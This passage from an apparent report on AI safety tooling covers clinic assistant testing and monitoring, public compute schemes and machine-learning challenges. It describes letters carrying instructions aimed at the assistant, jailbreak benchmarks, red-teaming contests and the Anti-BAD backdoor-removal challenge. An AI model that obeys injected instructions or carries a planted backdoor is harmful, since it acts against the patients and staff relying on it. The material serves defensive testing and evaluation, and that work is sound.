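The log should record each request, the documents the assistant read, the guard's score, the action, the recipient, the person who approved it and the model version. Without the documents and the version, the clinic can't reconstruct what went wrong. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* recommends watching for unexpected recipients, unusual numbers of messages and sequences of actions that don't fit the task. The clinic can program simple alerts for the first two without machine learning. The log will contain medical information, so the clinic must restrict who can read it and must delete it after a set time.

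Because staff review every flag, logs are good for measuring false alarms, but they are much less useful for measuring misses. In the example above, the guard leaves 9,891 requests unflagged, one of which is harmful. If staff reviewed a random 500 of those, they would have only a 5% chance of finding the harmful one. Reviewing the requests that scored just below the threshold is more likely to find misses. The clinic can also add known harmful test requests to the traffic and count how many the guard catches.

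### Testing before and after release

Free software takes care of much of the programming. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* is an open-source framework for testing language models, including ones that use tools or hold long conversations. Its listing on the Python Package Index mentions more than 200 ready-made evaluations. The institute has also published its working methods, as *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* describes. This lowers the barrier of expertise, but the clinic still has to write the tests that reflect its own work:

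1. Collect typical requests and documents, with patients' details replaced by invented ones. Include harmful requests, and letters that contain instructions to the assistant.
2. Write down what should happen in each case, such as "answers", "passes to a nurse" or "sends nothing".
3. Connect the assistant to a dummy mailbox and a copy of the database with invented patients, and run every case several times, because the answers vary.
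4. Score actions with a program that checks which messages went to whom. Score the wording of answers with a second language model, and have a clinician check a sample of its verdicts.

The harmless cases matter as much as the harmful ones, because an assistant that refuses everything would pass a test made up only of attacks. Even an assistant that resists all 60 malicious letters in a test could fail against 5% of similar letters, and a determined attacker will write letters unlike those in the test.

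AILuminate is more useful for choosing a model than for testing the finished assistant. It covers twelve kinds of hazard and has more than 24,000 prompts in each language, half of them public for practice and half private so that developers can't train on them. A set of tuned evaluator models judges the answers. The grades are mostly relative to a reference system. "Good" means 0.5 to 1.5 times as many harmful answers as that system, and "Very Good" means less than half as many. Only "Excellent" has a fixed standard, which is fewer than 0.1% harmful answers. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* reports that no system has achieved it.

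Each AILuminate test has one prompt and one answer, so it can't show what happens when an assistant reads a letter and then sends a message. According to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, a standard for agents is still in development. The practice prompts are a good source of general test cases, but a clinic would need to add questions about medicines, self-harm and other patients' records.

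After release, the clinic should rerun its tests whenever it changes the instructions, the guard or the permissions, and whenever the provider changes the model. Some providers let customers stay on a fixed version for a while, which gives the clinic time to test the new one before switching. The clinic should also add every real failure to the test set and make sure someone can switch off the assistant's ability to send messages without shutting down the rest.

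## Obtaining compute, model access and expertise

Someone who wants to use the methods described so far may lack computing power, access to a model's internals, or the knowledge to use either. Several governments now offer free or subsidised computing power to people outside the large laboratories. This helps researchers who develop and compare methods, but a clinic can do much of what it needs on a laptop or a processor rented for a day.

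### Three jobs and the compute they need

Suppose a clinic's network is the size of the one in the RETINA benchmark and processes photographs of 512 by 512 pixels. Running it on one photograph takes about 40 billion arithmetic operations. To calibrate the trained network with temperature scaling, the clinic runs it on perhaps 700 graded photographs. A laptop that performs 100 billion operations a second would do this in about five minutes.

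Training takes about three times as many operations per photograph, because the program also works backwards through the network to adjust the weights. Training an ensemble of five networks on RETINA's 35,126 photographs, with 100 passes through the data, would take

35,126 × 100 × 3 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × 5 ≈ 2 × 10¹⁸ operations.

The laptop would need about eight months. A data-centre processor that sustains 50 trillion operations a second would need about 12 hours, which would cost about $30 at the $2.39 an hour that Waibl and colleagues paid for an H100.

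Testing a large language model mostly requires memory. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, more than a typical laptop or a single H100 GPU can hold. Suppose a team asks it 5,000 questions ten times each and the answers average 500 tokens, or 25 million tokens in total. If four rented H100s produce 2,000 tokens a second, the test takes about three and a half hours. With a hosted model, the team needs no GPUs of its own and pays for the tokens.

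For comparison, the table also includes a research project, the record CIFAR-10 defence by Bartoldson and colleagues, with its trial runs. A GPU hour is one graphics processor running for one hour.

| Job | GPU hours | Cost at $2.39 an hour | Suitable machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrating a finished classifier | None | None | Laptop |
| Training a five-member ensemble | 12 | $30 | One rented processor |
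| Testing a 70-billion-weight language model | 14 | $35 | Four rented processors |
| Developing the record CIFAR-10 defence | At least 7,000 | At least $17,000 | Public supercomputer |

These are rough estimates, but even if the real figures were three times as high, only the last job would justify applying for public compute.

### How governments allocate public compute

In the United States, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers, teachers and students access to computing power, data and models from public bodies and companies. It began as a pilot in January 2024 and was due to expire in January 2026 (Government Executive, 2026), but is now becoming permanent. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the National Science Foundation (NSF) has awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to run it. The award pays for coordination, a single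 portal, training and user support. *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent*, a post on Granted AI's commercial grants blog, gives the total capacity as about 3.77 exaFLOPS (3.77 × 10¹⁸ operations a second). If that figure is for the low-precision arithmetic common in AI, it equals fewer than 4,000 H100s.

The UK's AI Research Resource offers time on two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Zenith in Cambridge. *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, from Britain's public research funder UKRI, describes an entry-level "Gateway" route that suits first-time users and people testing new methods. The EU's AI Factories are centres that provide computing time and advice around public supercomputers. EuroHPC, the joint body that buys the machines, was setting up 19 of these centres in 2026 (EuroHPC JU, 2026).

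India's government subsidises the use of processors (GPUs) that private companies own, according to The Indian Express' *India’s GPU capacity may triple to 100,000 by 2026-end*. The price is ₹65 per GPU hour, less than one US dollar, according to the government's Press Information Bureau. Users apply through a portal run by IndiaAI, the government's AI programme.

| | US | UK | EU | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
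| Size | About 3.77 exaFLOPS (Granted AI) | 5,448 chips in Isambard-AI, plus Zenith | 19 AI Factories | More than 38,000 GPUs |
| Who may apply | Researchers, teachers, students | Researchers in universities, companies and other organisations | Small companies and researchers, by separate routes | Researchers, students, small companies, government bodies |
| Smaller awards | Monthly rounds (Granted AI) | 10,000 GPU hours, after about a month | Small companies: up to 50,000 GPU hours, approved within four working days. Researchers: up to about three months' wait | Under 5,000 GPU hours, approved automatically after registration |
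| Share reserved for safety work | None stated | Allocation for the AI Security Institute, size not given | None stated | None stated |

A Gateway award must be used within three months, so it amounts to fewer than five processors running constantly. That is still probably enough to repeat all the work behind the record CIFAR-10 defence. A member of staff reviews each application and places it in one of three tiers. The top tier gets resources first, partly by lottery, and people who have never used the machines have priority. Academics pay nothing, but companies must cover part of a project's costs. For a small company's feasibility study, the free compute can make up at most 70% of the total cost. UKRI also offers 20,000 GPU hours through a route for small and medium-sized businesses developing AI products.

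In the EU, a small company can get computing time much faster than a university researcher. LUMI's *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories* lists three routes for industry, all free for small and medium-sized companies. Beginners get access within two working days, and larger requests of up to 50,000 GPU hours get a decision within four. University researchers apply under EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025), which has a deadline roughly every two months and gives access within a month of each. Someone who just misses a deadline could therefore wait about three months. A doctoral student with a year left also needs a quick answer, and it is hard to see why a student's small request needs a slower procedure.

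### When cheap processors stand idle

India's AI compute portal shows that low prices don't guarantee use. Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026) reports that the portal had just over 300 users in February 2026, with 15,114 of about 40,000 GPUs in use. Researchers need an h-index of at least 5 (five papers with at least five citations each) or an equivalent citation record, which excludes most practitioners and many young researchers. Requests for more than 5,000 hours go to a committee that publishes its decisions on the 10th of the following month. TelecomTalk's *Over 38,000 GPUs Onboarded on AI Compute Portal Under IndiaAI Mission* reports that the government had approved 190 projects by March 2026, including 78 for government bodies and 36 for researchers and students.

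Bureaucracy may not be the only reason for the low use. Singh (2026), in *India's AI compute race*, interviewed users and suppliers with other complaints. One said that much of the hardware is better suited to running models than to training them. Another said that a seven-day limit on each lease puts longer training runs at risk.

The Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, proposes vouchers that users could spend with any approved cloud provider, on condition that they publish the resulting models and datasets. Vouchers would reduce waiting, and the condition would suit researchers who contribute to a public toolbox, but not hospitals, which usually can't publish their patients' data. The UK government's *Cloud access call*, a similar scheme without the publication rule, offered small and medium-sized companies up to £400,000 of cloud credits per project, but accepted applications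 for only one week in July 2026.

### The gap with private laboratories

Isambard-AI, the UK's most powerful public computing facility, has 5,448 chips and draws about 5 megawatts, at roughly one kilowatt per chip. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, listed Colossus 2, a private site, as the largest AI data centre in operation in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts. Measured by power, Colossus 2 is about 170 times as large, although this measure is imperfect because some chips do more work per watt than others.

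Government plans would narrow this gap but not close it. The UK intends to expand its public AI computing capacity at least twentyfold by 2030. Twenty machines the size of Isambard-AI would use about a ninth as much power as Colossus 2 already does. The EU wants "AI Gigafactories" with at least three to four times as many advanced processors as its most powerful AI Factories. But EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) gives bidders on one of its two lots until February 2027, so these sites won't be available soon.

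The gap in compute barely hinders outside researchers who want to calibrate a classifier or compare uncertainty methods on medical images, but no outsider can afford to train a leading language model with a safety method to see how the method behaves. Outsiders can only test such models after they have been trained, and how much they learn depends on the access they get.

### Four levels of access to a model

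Each level in the table includes everything above it.

| Level | What the user gets | Safety work it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | The model's answers | Comparing repeated answers, asking for stated confidence, trying attacks |
| Probabilities | The probability of each class or token | Temperature scaling, referral by entropy, checks based on token probabilities |
| Internal states | The numbers that pass between layers | Probes for unreliable answers, detection of unfamiliar inputs, research on how the model reaches an answer |
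| Weights | A complete copy | Adversarial training, Monte Carlo dropout, tests of whether retraining removes the safeguards |

A team that downloads an open-weight model has all four levels in principle, but it may not have a machine that can hold the model. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up 2,000 gigabytes, which would fill the memory of 25 H100s just to load it. The National Deep Inference Fabric, based at Northeastern University in the United States, lets researchers share the hardware. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes it as a way for US researchers to explore the internal computations of large language models. The service keeps the models on a supercomputer and runs the experiments researchers send it, so a small group can read a large model's internal states from an ordinary computer. This makes compute less of a barrier, but it doesn't provide access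 to closed models whose owners haven't shared them.

Some companies give approved researchers free credits for their closed models. Credits pay for more queries but don't provide deeper access, so a researcher with a large budget may still be unable to train a probe on a model's internal activations. Governments can sometimes negotiate more access. The UK AI Security Institute advertises "priority access to top models" for its staff, but a university group or a clinic doesn't get the same access.

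Attacking a hosted model can also be risky for the tester. If she tries to make it write malware, she may break the provider's terms of use, and the provider could close her account or sue her. The provider can offer legal protection by promising not to sue people who test in good faith, report what they find and leave other users' data alone. It should also promise not to close their accounts, because a researcher who loses access can't finish the work. Only a change in the law could protect her from prosecution or from claims by third parties.

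### Training, grants and outside checks

Public compute programmes increasingly include help with using the machines. The new NAIRR centre will offer training and documentation, and EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025) says beginners will get guidance from the AI Factory that hosts them. This teaches people to run programs on a supercomputer, but a clinic also has to decide which program to run and whether to believe the result, which is harder.

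Grants can pay for expertise. In *Strengthening AI resilience*, the UK AI Security Institute announced 20 grants of up to £200,000 for work on protecting society and critical infrastructure from AI failures. One supports a project on the oversight of language models in clinics, and another studies how to evaluate and certify AI agents that operate computers. Fewer than 7% of the more than 300 applicants succeeded. The grants fund research, so a clinic that only wants to install a tested method has no new research to propose.

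Another approach is to give people without AI expertise the means to audit a system themselves. Responsible AI UK's *PHAWM* describes a project, led by the University of Glasgow and running until March 2028, that is building software to guide nurses, patients, curators and others through an audit. The project is also working towards a certification framework. One of its test cases is SPARRA, a tool that predicts which people in Scotland will need emergency hospital admission in the next year and covers about 80% of the population. AI experts have already found bias in SPARRA, but the detailed dataset isn't public, which hampers the wider audit. Better software can't solve that problem, because even people who know how to check for bias need data to do it.

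### What followed the 2026 summit in India

The Alignment Project, a fund led by the UK's AI Security Institute, supports outside research on making advanced AI systems behave as people intend. As the AI Impact Summit in India closed on 20 February 2026, the British government announced in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* that the fund would have £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries, an average of about £450,000 each if they shared the whole sum. Recipients can also get cloud computing and credits for hosted models, so one application can provide money, compute and model access.

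The announcement promised a second round, but the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now lists applications as closed and describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. The institute does expect to offer other academic grants. Researchers who finish a first project with this money can't count on the same fund for their next one.

India, the host, was already sharing datasets and models through its national platform, AIKosh. The Press Information Bureau counted 7,541 datasets and 273 models there in February 2026. Users had downloaded items 26,000 times by December 2025, or roughly three times per item. This suggests that many of the datasets attract little interest, although a single download by the right hospital could still be valuable.

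Progress on processors is harder to judge. Before the summit, the head of IndiaAI expected the country to have roughly 100,000 subsidised GPUs by the end of 2026. Singh's June report still gave a figure of just over 38,000. By October, 14 companies had successfully bid to supply processors, but Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reports that they are likely to sell capacity abroad too. Because the government doesn't own these machines, a higher total may not give Indian researchers more computing time.

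### Coding agents as a substitute for expertise

AI coding agents, which write and run programs from instructions in plain language, could remove much of the need to program. A clinician can ask an agent to add temperature scaling to a network and plot its referral curve. A few years ago, she would have needed a colleague who could implement the method from its paper.

Code that runs correctly can still test the wrong thing. Implementing a known method is easier than open-ended research because the steps are settled and the results can be compared with published ones. The danger is a mistake that produces no error message. An agent might put photographs of one of a patient's eyes in the training set and photographs of the other in the test set, which would make the network seem better on new patients than it is. It might fit the temperature on the same photographs it uses to measure calibration.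 It might also forget to halve the certified radius when using a borrowed denoiser.

A non-specialist can catch some of these mistakes without reading the code:

1. Have the agent run its program on a public benchmark and compare the result with the published one. A RETINA network that should be 90.9% accurate and comes out at 97% points to an error.
2. Shuffle the correct answers at random and train again. The AUC on the test set should fall to about 50%, and if it doesn't, information is probably leaking into the test.
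3. Check a property that the method must have. Temperature scaling, for example, should never change which answer the network favours.
4. Keep some graded cases that the agent never sees, and score the finished system on them.

The last check is the most useful, because it doesn't depend on guessing what the agent got wrong. But it can't show whether the cases resemble the clinic's future patients. An agent therefore replaces much programming skill but little of the judgement needed to design a test. Seger and colleagues' warning about overconfidence in AI-assisted code also applies here.

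### Does public compute speed up the wrong work?

Critics can object that cheap computing time helps people make AI more powerful at least as much as it helps them make it safer. The way governments allocate that time gives this objection some support. Two UK government calls are examples. *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) invited researchers "developing frontier AI capabilities" and included defence among its priorities. *AI open access call* (2026) offered up to 8 million GPU hours on Isambard-AI, 800 times the size of a Gateway award. It covered subjects such as fusion energy, materials and medicine, and did not include safety among its priority areas.

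But most of that work has little to do with making general-purpose AI more dangerous. A model that predicts the properties of a new alloy, for example, doesn't bring anyone closer to an AI system that escapes human control. The awards are also relatively small. The largest in the open access call, 1.4 million GPU hours, would cost about $3.3 million at the H100 price above, while developing a leading general-purpose system costs hundreds of millions. Public compute on this scale adds very little to what the leading laboratories can already do, but it could make a large difference to a university group that has no other compute.

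The argument from scale is incomplete, because an experiment that uses little compute can produce an idea that makes every laboratory's training more efficient. No allocation rule can fully prevent this, and some safety research has the same effect. For example, a network that can identify which of its answers are uncertain is both safer and a better product.

The stronger criticism is that governments rarely set aside computing time for safety research. The founding grant for Isambard-AI, reproduced in the University of Bristol's *Isambard AI Project Description*, lists research on reducing risks from advanced AI, "particularly AI safety", among the machine's purposes. STFC (2024), a British research council, listed the government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) among the bodies with a share of the machine. Outside researchers have no such share and compete with everyone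 else. In India, Omprakash Subbarao, who runs a research company linked to the Indian Institute of Science, told Singh that he would start by giving researchers in safety and multilingual language processing a basic allocation with very little paperwork. Another of Singh's interviewees wanted subsidised GPUs concentrated on a few deserving players instead, because scale matters so much for leading models.

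Subbarao's proposal is more convincing for safety methods, since researchers can achieve a lot with a few thousand GPU hours. Isambard-AI could provide at most about 48 million GPU hours a year, and a hundred awards the size of Gateway's would use 1 million of them, or about 2%. Deciding who qualifies would be harder, because applicants would have a reason to call almost anything safety research. A funder could ask each project to publish a test of robustness or uncertainty that others can rerun, which is much easier to check than an applicant's intentions.

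## Running public challenges and maintaining shared tools

Researchers who invent a way to measure uncertainty usually also choose the data and the score for testing it, so they can favour their own method without meaning to. Stolovitzky, Saez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *AI Competitions and Benchmarks*, call this the "self-assessment trap". In a public challenge, someone else sets the test and withholds the answers. Gal's fellowship also relied on challenges to supply tools for its toolbox.

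Stolovitzky and colleagues give examples of outsiders winning. In 1714 Britain offered a prize for a way to find longitude at sea, and John Harrison, a carpenter and clockmaker, won it. In a modern contest on data about the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, none of the top ten entrants was a particle physicist. These examples are hand-picked, but they show that people without training in a field can solve its problems if someone else supplies the question, the data and the scoring method.

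### Setting up a challenge

Suppose several eye clinics want a better way to decide which photographs a doctor should see. They could run a challenge like this:

1. Clinic staff describe the decision and say which mistakes are worst, and the organisers turn this into a score.
2. The organisers collect new graded photographs. They publish one part for training and keep the grades of two other parts, a development set and a final set, to themselves.
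3. They publish a simple working method, the baseline, with its code and its score.
4. For a few months, entrants submit a limited number of times and see their scores on the development set.
5. Each team then submits one program, and the organisers run it once on the final set.
6. The winners release their code under an open licence, and an organisation named in advance keeps it working.

Most of this follows *Challenge design roadmap* (Escalante, Guyon and colleagues, 2024). *Challenge design roadmap* warns against scoring by plain error rate, which gives missed disease and false alarms equal weight. It also advises organisers to ask one main question per contest and put separate questions in separate tracks. The M5 forecasting competition, for example, had one track for forecasts and another for their uncertainty. Separate tracks would be a mistake for the eye clinics, which need predictions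 and uncertainty estimates to work together.

The baseline shows whether the task is too easy or too hard. Newcomers also need less expertise to take part, because they can start from a working program.

The final test set has to be large. If a method is 90% accurate, its measured accuracy on 1,000 photographs will typically be off by about one percentage point. With 50 equally good methods whose mistakes are unrelated, the luckiest would appear about two points better than it is. On 10,000 photographs, that overestimate shrinks to about 0.7 points. Real entries tend to make some of the same mistakes, which reduces the effect, but a narrow win among many entries is still weak evidence that the winning method is better.

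Many contests let entrants download the test inputs and upload predictions. This is cheap, but a team could grade the photographs by hand or adapt its method to them. Another chapter of *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2023), on the platforms that host contests, notes that entrants know less about the test data when they submit code instead. The organisers then have to pay for the computing. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), a contest about how AI models work internally, allows each entry an hour per problem on a machine with eight graphics processors (GPUs). A test of 50 such problems could take 400 GPU hours per entry, or about $950 at the hourly price Waibl and colleagues paid for an H100 GPU.

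Contests can also reward whoever has the most compute. *Data-Efficient Challenges in Visual Inductive Priors* (2025) reviews contests in training image models on little data and finds that larger ensembles tended to do better in all of them. Organisers can prescribe the network, cap the computing time or, as in the AIMO contest, lend processors to entrants who apply.

Escalante and colleagues quote a more thorough proposal by the machine-learning researcher Frank Hutter. He complains that, among skilled teams, the one with the most people and engineering effort often wins, and nobody can tell which part of its system made the difference. He would hold a separate contest for each part, such as preparing the data or training the network, and keep everything else the same. Organisers could then use the best parts in the other contests. This would suit a toolbox, since practitioners need parts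 they can add to their existing systems.

### How a leaderboard gives away its answers

A hidden test set leaks a little information every time it returns a score. Suppose an entrant submits 100 sets of random yes-or-no answers for 1,000 eye photographs. Some sets will score slightly above 50% and others slightly below. She reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, then takes a majority vote over all 100 sets for each photograph. The vote will be right about 60% of the time, or about 79% with 1,000 submissions, but on new photographs it would be right only half the time.

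Few people cheat so openly, but a team that keeps whichever version scores best does something similar by accident. A larger test set helps: with 10,000 photographs, the 100 random submissions would reach only about 53%.

*Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) calls unlimited submissions dangerous for this reason and notes that organisers normally limit how many each identified participant can make. Entrants can get around a limit by opening more accounts. The organisers of the contests on learning from little data saw some evidence of this but couldn't prove it, so they took no action.

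Organisers can also round the scores they display, which hides small differences. The final phase works better, because participants can't tune a method to a test set without seeing any scores from it. Escalante and colleagues say overfitting to leaderboards "seems to have largely disappeared" since contests adopted this design.

That may be true within a contest, but it doesn't protect a benchmark that researchers use for years. RETINA's Indian and American photographs are both public, so anyone can compare dozens of versions of a method on them and publish the best. CASP, a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins, avoids this by using new proteins every two years, whose shapes only the organisers know. It has run since 1994, and the AI system AlphaFold showed its unprecedented accuracy there. A group of clinics could do the same by grading a new set of photographs each year, but someone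 would have to pay the graders.

### A contest in approximating the Bayesian ideal

In August 2021 the University of Oxford (2021) announced that Gal's group was helping to organise two challenges for that year's NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One of them, "Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning", asked entrants to match the predictions of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo using methods that need much less compute. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is nearly exact but takes far too much compute for normal use.

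*Evaluating Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2022) reports the results of a public challenge whose tasks included recognising images, predicting numbers from tables, and working with medical images and data that had shifted since training. The organisers also released baselines, including deep ensembles and variational methods.

*Getting Started*, the competition's guide for entrants, explains what to submit. For images, entrants gave a probability for each class. For tabular data, they gave 1,000 values drawn from their method's predicted distribution for each test case. The organisers scored submissions by how closely they matched the reference, so entrants got no extra credit for being right more often than the reference.

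This design greatly reduced the compute that entrants needed. The guide recommended Colab, an online service with free graphics processors, and the rules required everyone to use the same network for each dataset, so entrants couldn't win by using a larger one. A few people with enormous computing power had produced reference samples that anyone with a free account could check their results against. These samples remain available, so researchers can still test new methods against them.

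The contest attracted hundreds of submissions from many teams. The winners were Thomas Möllenhoff, Yuesong Shen, Gian Maria Marconi, Peter Nickl and Mohammad Emtiyaz Khan (RIKEN-AIP, 2021). Four were from RIKEN-AIP, a Japanese research centre, and one was from the Technical University of Munich. Their announcement, Team ApproxBayes' *Neurips* (2021), says they won both tracks, one with a single dataset and the other with several.

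A network's training can end at many different settings of the weights that fit the data about equally well, and all the winning entries represented several of these distinct solutions. Mean-field variational inference describes the uncertainty around only one. The organisers conclude that researchers should stop treating deep ensembles, which also combine several solutions, as a "non-Bayesian" alternative. This agrees with Izmailov and colleagues' results, in which an ensemble matched the reference more often than variational inference did. A team with limited time would therefore probably gain more from training a second network than from describing the uncertainty around the first in more detail.

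The organisers also expect better approximations to make AI systems more reliable in use, but the contest could not test this. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did worse on corrupted images than methods that need much less computation, and an entry that copied its mistakes would have scored well. The winners showed that they could approximate the Bayesian ideal with little computation, which is useful to a clinic only if the ideal works on the clinic's photographs.

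### The Shifts Challenge

The other competition used the Shifts data on weather, translation and traffic. In OATML's *Introducing the Shifts Challenge* (2021), Gal's group criticised many earlier robustness tests for relying on artificial changes such as blur. The group hoped Shifts would become "a default testbed" for new methods.

Yandex Research's *Outcomes of the Shifts Challenge* reports that 50 participants from 13 countries took part in the development phase, and that 17 teams and individuals continued to the final phase. First prize in each track was $5,000. For the final phase, according to Yandex Research's *Shifts Challenge*, the organisers released new inputs without the answers, gave teams three weeks to submit predictions, and then spent three weeks verifying the entries.

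Ivan Bondarenko, of Novosibirsk State University and the Chinese company Huawei, won the weather track. The score was the area under the error-retention curve, where lower is better. *More layers! End-to-end regression and uncertainty on tabular data with deep learning* (Bondarenko, 2021) reports a score of 1.141, about 15% lower than the baseline's 1.335. The runner-up, team CabbeanWeather, scored 1.158. The baseline came 55th of 73 submitted methods.

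Bondarenko replaced the baseline's ten sets of decision trees with an ensemble of 20 neural networks, each with 18 hidden layers. He argues that the networks won because they extrapolate better than trees to unfamiliar conditions. That is plausible, but he also changed how he prepared the data, how he trained the models and how many he averaged, so his result has the problem Hutter describes.

His three entries, which took the top three places, help separate the effects of some of these changes because they differed in only two features. Removing both features raised the score from 1.141 to 1.153, which gave up only about 7% of his lead over the baseline. A practitioner could therefore use the simplest version and lose very little.

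The translation track had no winner, because nobody beat the organisers' baseline. The motion track, in which models predicted where vehicles would be over the next five seconds, had the largest improvements. The table gives results from *3rd Place Solution for NeurIPS 2021 Shifts Challenge* (Tseng, Lin and colleagues, 2021). Lower is better in every column.

| Entry | Competition score | Weighted distance error | Distance error of closest guess |
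|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' baseline | 10.572 | 1.082 | 0.824 |
| 1st, SBteam | 2.571 | 1.850 | 0.526 |
| 2nd, Alexey & Dmitry | 2.619 | 1.326 | 0.495 |
| 3rd, Tseng and colleagues | 8.637 | 1.017 | 0.799 |

The top two teams cut the competition score by about three quarters. But the order was reversed on weighted distance error, which averages the errors of a model's guesses, weighted by its confidence in each. The third-place team did best, the baseline came next, and the winner was 71% worse than the baseline.

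The organisers originally planned to base the ranking on weighted distance error. Yandex Research's *Vehicle Motion Prediction* explains that they dropped it because it handles cases with several possible outcomes poorly. Suppose a car at a junction is equally likely to go left or right, and the two paths are 10 metres apart on average. A model that predicts both paths with 50% confidence each gets a weighted error of 5 metres, whichever way the car goes. A model that predicts one path down the middle also gets 5 metres, although no car will take that path. The new score was based on the probability a model gives to what actually happened, which favours the first model.

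The change seems right for a self-driving car, which has to be ready for both turns. But *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction* (2023) criticises the new score for assuming that the spread of possible positions is the same in every case. The choice of score decided who won. The right score depends on how the car's planning software uses the predictions, so machine-learning researchers can't choose it without the engineers who build that software.

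The third-place team trained its models for a day on one machine with V100 processors, already an older type in 2021. Small groups could evidently win prizes without much compute. But the named winners of both challenges were mostly machine-learning researchers, so the contests opened up development to more specialists but did much less for practitioners.

### From winning entry to maintained tool

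The plan for shared benchmarks is older than the fellowship. The University of Oxford's *Real World Benchmarks for Deep Probabilistic AI* describes a project, begun in September 2018, to build realistic tests with Intel Labs and hold a public competition based on them. Filos and colleagues' retina benchmark followed in 2019. Its code, *Bayesian Deep Learning Benchmarks*, was an early version of the toolbox.

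Gal's group no longer updates that code. Band and colleagues added its successor, the RETINA benchmark, to Google's Uncertainty Baselines repository, with a program for running each method and trained networks chosen from more than 400 configurations. Methods and datasets in the repository follow the same conventions, so a researcher can try a method on retinal photographs and then on other data without rewriting it.

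The fellowship's plan was to turn competition entries into the tools. But Band and colleagues implemented RETINA's methods from published research, and Bondarenko put his winning program in his own repository. Anyone who wants to use his program has to find it, work out which parts matter, and repair it when the software it relies on changes.

This makes it important to distinguish research use from adoption. Research use is easy to document because it produces papers. In the 2023 paper on trajectory prediction, for example, a model tested on the Shifts traffic data beat the next best method by 23% on the measure behind the competition score. Adoption would mean that a clinic or company relies on one of these methods in its daily work. Yandex Research's account of the outcomes lists winners, talks and a panel discussion, but no product that uses a winning model, even though the data came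 from Yandex's own services.

A hospital may be using the code without telling anyone, since open-source software needs no registration. But adoption would probably be difficult. Uncertainty Baselines helps researchers test whether a new method beats older ones on a fixed set of photographs, while a clinic needs a program that accepts photographs from its own camera and lists the patients to refer, and someone to call when the program stops working. The available evidence shows that the challenges helped research, but not yet that they helped practitioners.

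Organisers have tried several ways to stop code from being abandoned. *Towards impactful challenges* (2023) recommends turning a finished contest into a permanent benchmark that keeps every submission, with its code and documentation, and lets users sort the results by several scores. Users who care about different kinds of mistakes from the organisers can then find the submission that does best on the score that matters to them. The Shifts Challenge instead became an independent international collaboration, which ran a new challenge in 2022.

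General software libraries are more useful to people with their own data. Torch-Uncertainty, which Lafage and colleagues used for their comparisons, collects many methods in one package. Once a method is in such a library, it depends on the library's maintainers instead of its inventor. Contest organisers could require winners to submit their method to a library in a form its maintainers will accept, and hold back part of the prize until the code has run for a year on up-to-date software. This would cost little and reward work that leaderboards don't measure.

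### What the large companies supplied

A university group could now build a benchmark like RETINA without Google's computers, though it might lack engineers like Google's. Four of RETINA's nine authors worked at Google, and the work took 20 GPU days and more than 100 days on TPUs, Google's specialised processors. That is about 2,900 processor hours, which would cost about $7,000 if a TPU hour cost the same as an H100 hour. A single Gateway award from the UK's public computing programme provides 10,000 GPU hours, more than three times as many, which leaves room for some difference between the processors.

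Yandex would be harder to replace. The weather data came from a system that Yandex uses for real-time forecasting, and consist of 10 million rows, each with 123 measurements and forecasts. The traffic data came from its self-driving cars, and in 2021 OATML described the dataset as the largest of its kind, with almost 50% more footage than a rival from Waymo. Yandex's translation service also labelled the Reddit posts. A grant for computing time would not have paid for any of this, and most university groups have no fleet of cars to collect driving data.

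A company that supplies the data also influences which problems researchers work on. The three Shifts tasks matched three of Yandex's businesses, and Yandex employees led the organising team. Malinin and colleagues argue that the weather data can stand in for medical and financial records, which are hard to share. All three types of data combine different kinds of measurement, cover some groups poorly and change over time.

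The comparison is reasonable for the form of the data, but it doesn't show that the best method for weather is also the best for patients. Filos and colleagues' retina results are a reason for doubt, because methods that ranked well on small tables did worse on photographs. Shifts 2.0 addressed this more directly by adding hospital scans, including the private set from Lausanne on which outsiders can have their programs scored.

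Where the data are private, this arrangement gives a hospital some of the influence that Yandex had. The hospital can decide what the test measures without employing a machine-learning team, though it needs people to label the data and a secure computer to run the entries on.

### Contests in attack and defence

A contest about deliberate attacks needs a different design, because a fixed test set can't represent an attacker who adapts. In a red-teaming competition, the organisers provide a model with safeguards and reward anyone who gets past them. The model's defenders can then use the successful attacks for training and testing. They learn less if nobody succeeds, because that result depends on how many people tried, how skilled they were and how large the prize was.

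Contests can also test defences. The Anti-BAD Challenge (2026) asked teams to remove backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone plants in a model so that a trigger, such as an odd phrase, sets them off. This matters to anyone who downloads a model from a stranger. The score combined how useful the model remained, *U*, and how well the team removed the backdoor, *M*, through their geometric mean:

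score = √(*U* × *M*).

A team that removed the backdoor completely but halved the model's usefulness would get √(0.5 × 1), or 71%. A team that removed the backdoor but made the model useless would get zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 50%, so teams can't score well by wrecking the model.

AIST_ICT won with 91.0%, ahead of UNIST with 87.1%. The winner's scores on the six tasks ranged from 76.2% to 95.8%, and UNIST narrowly beat it on three. Practitioners should check the results on the task closest to their own application before adopting the overall winner's method. The defences were tested only against backdoors the organisers had chosen.

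### An organisation whose job is maintenance

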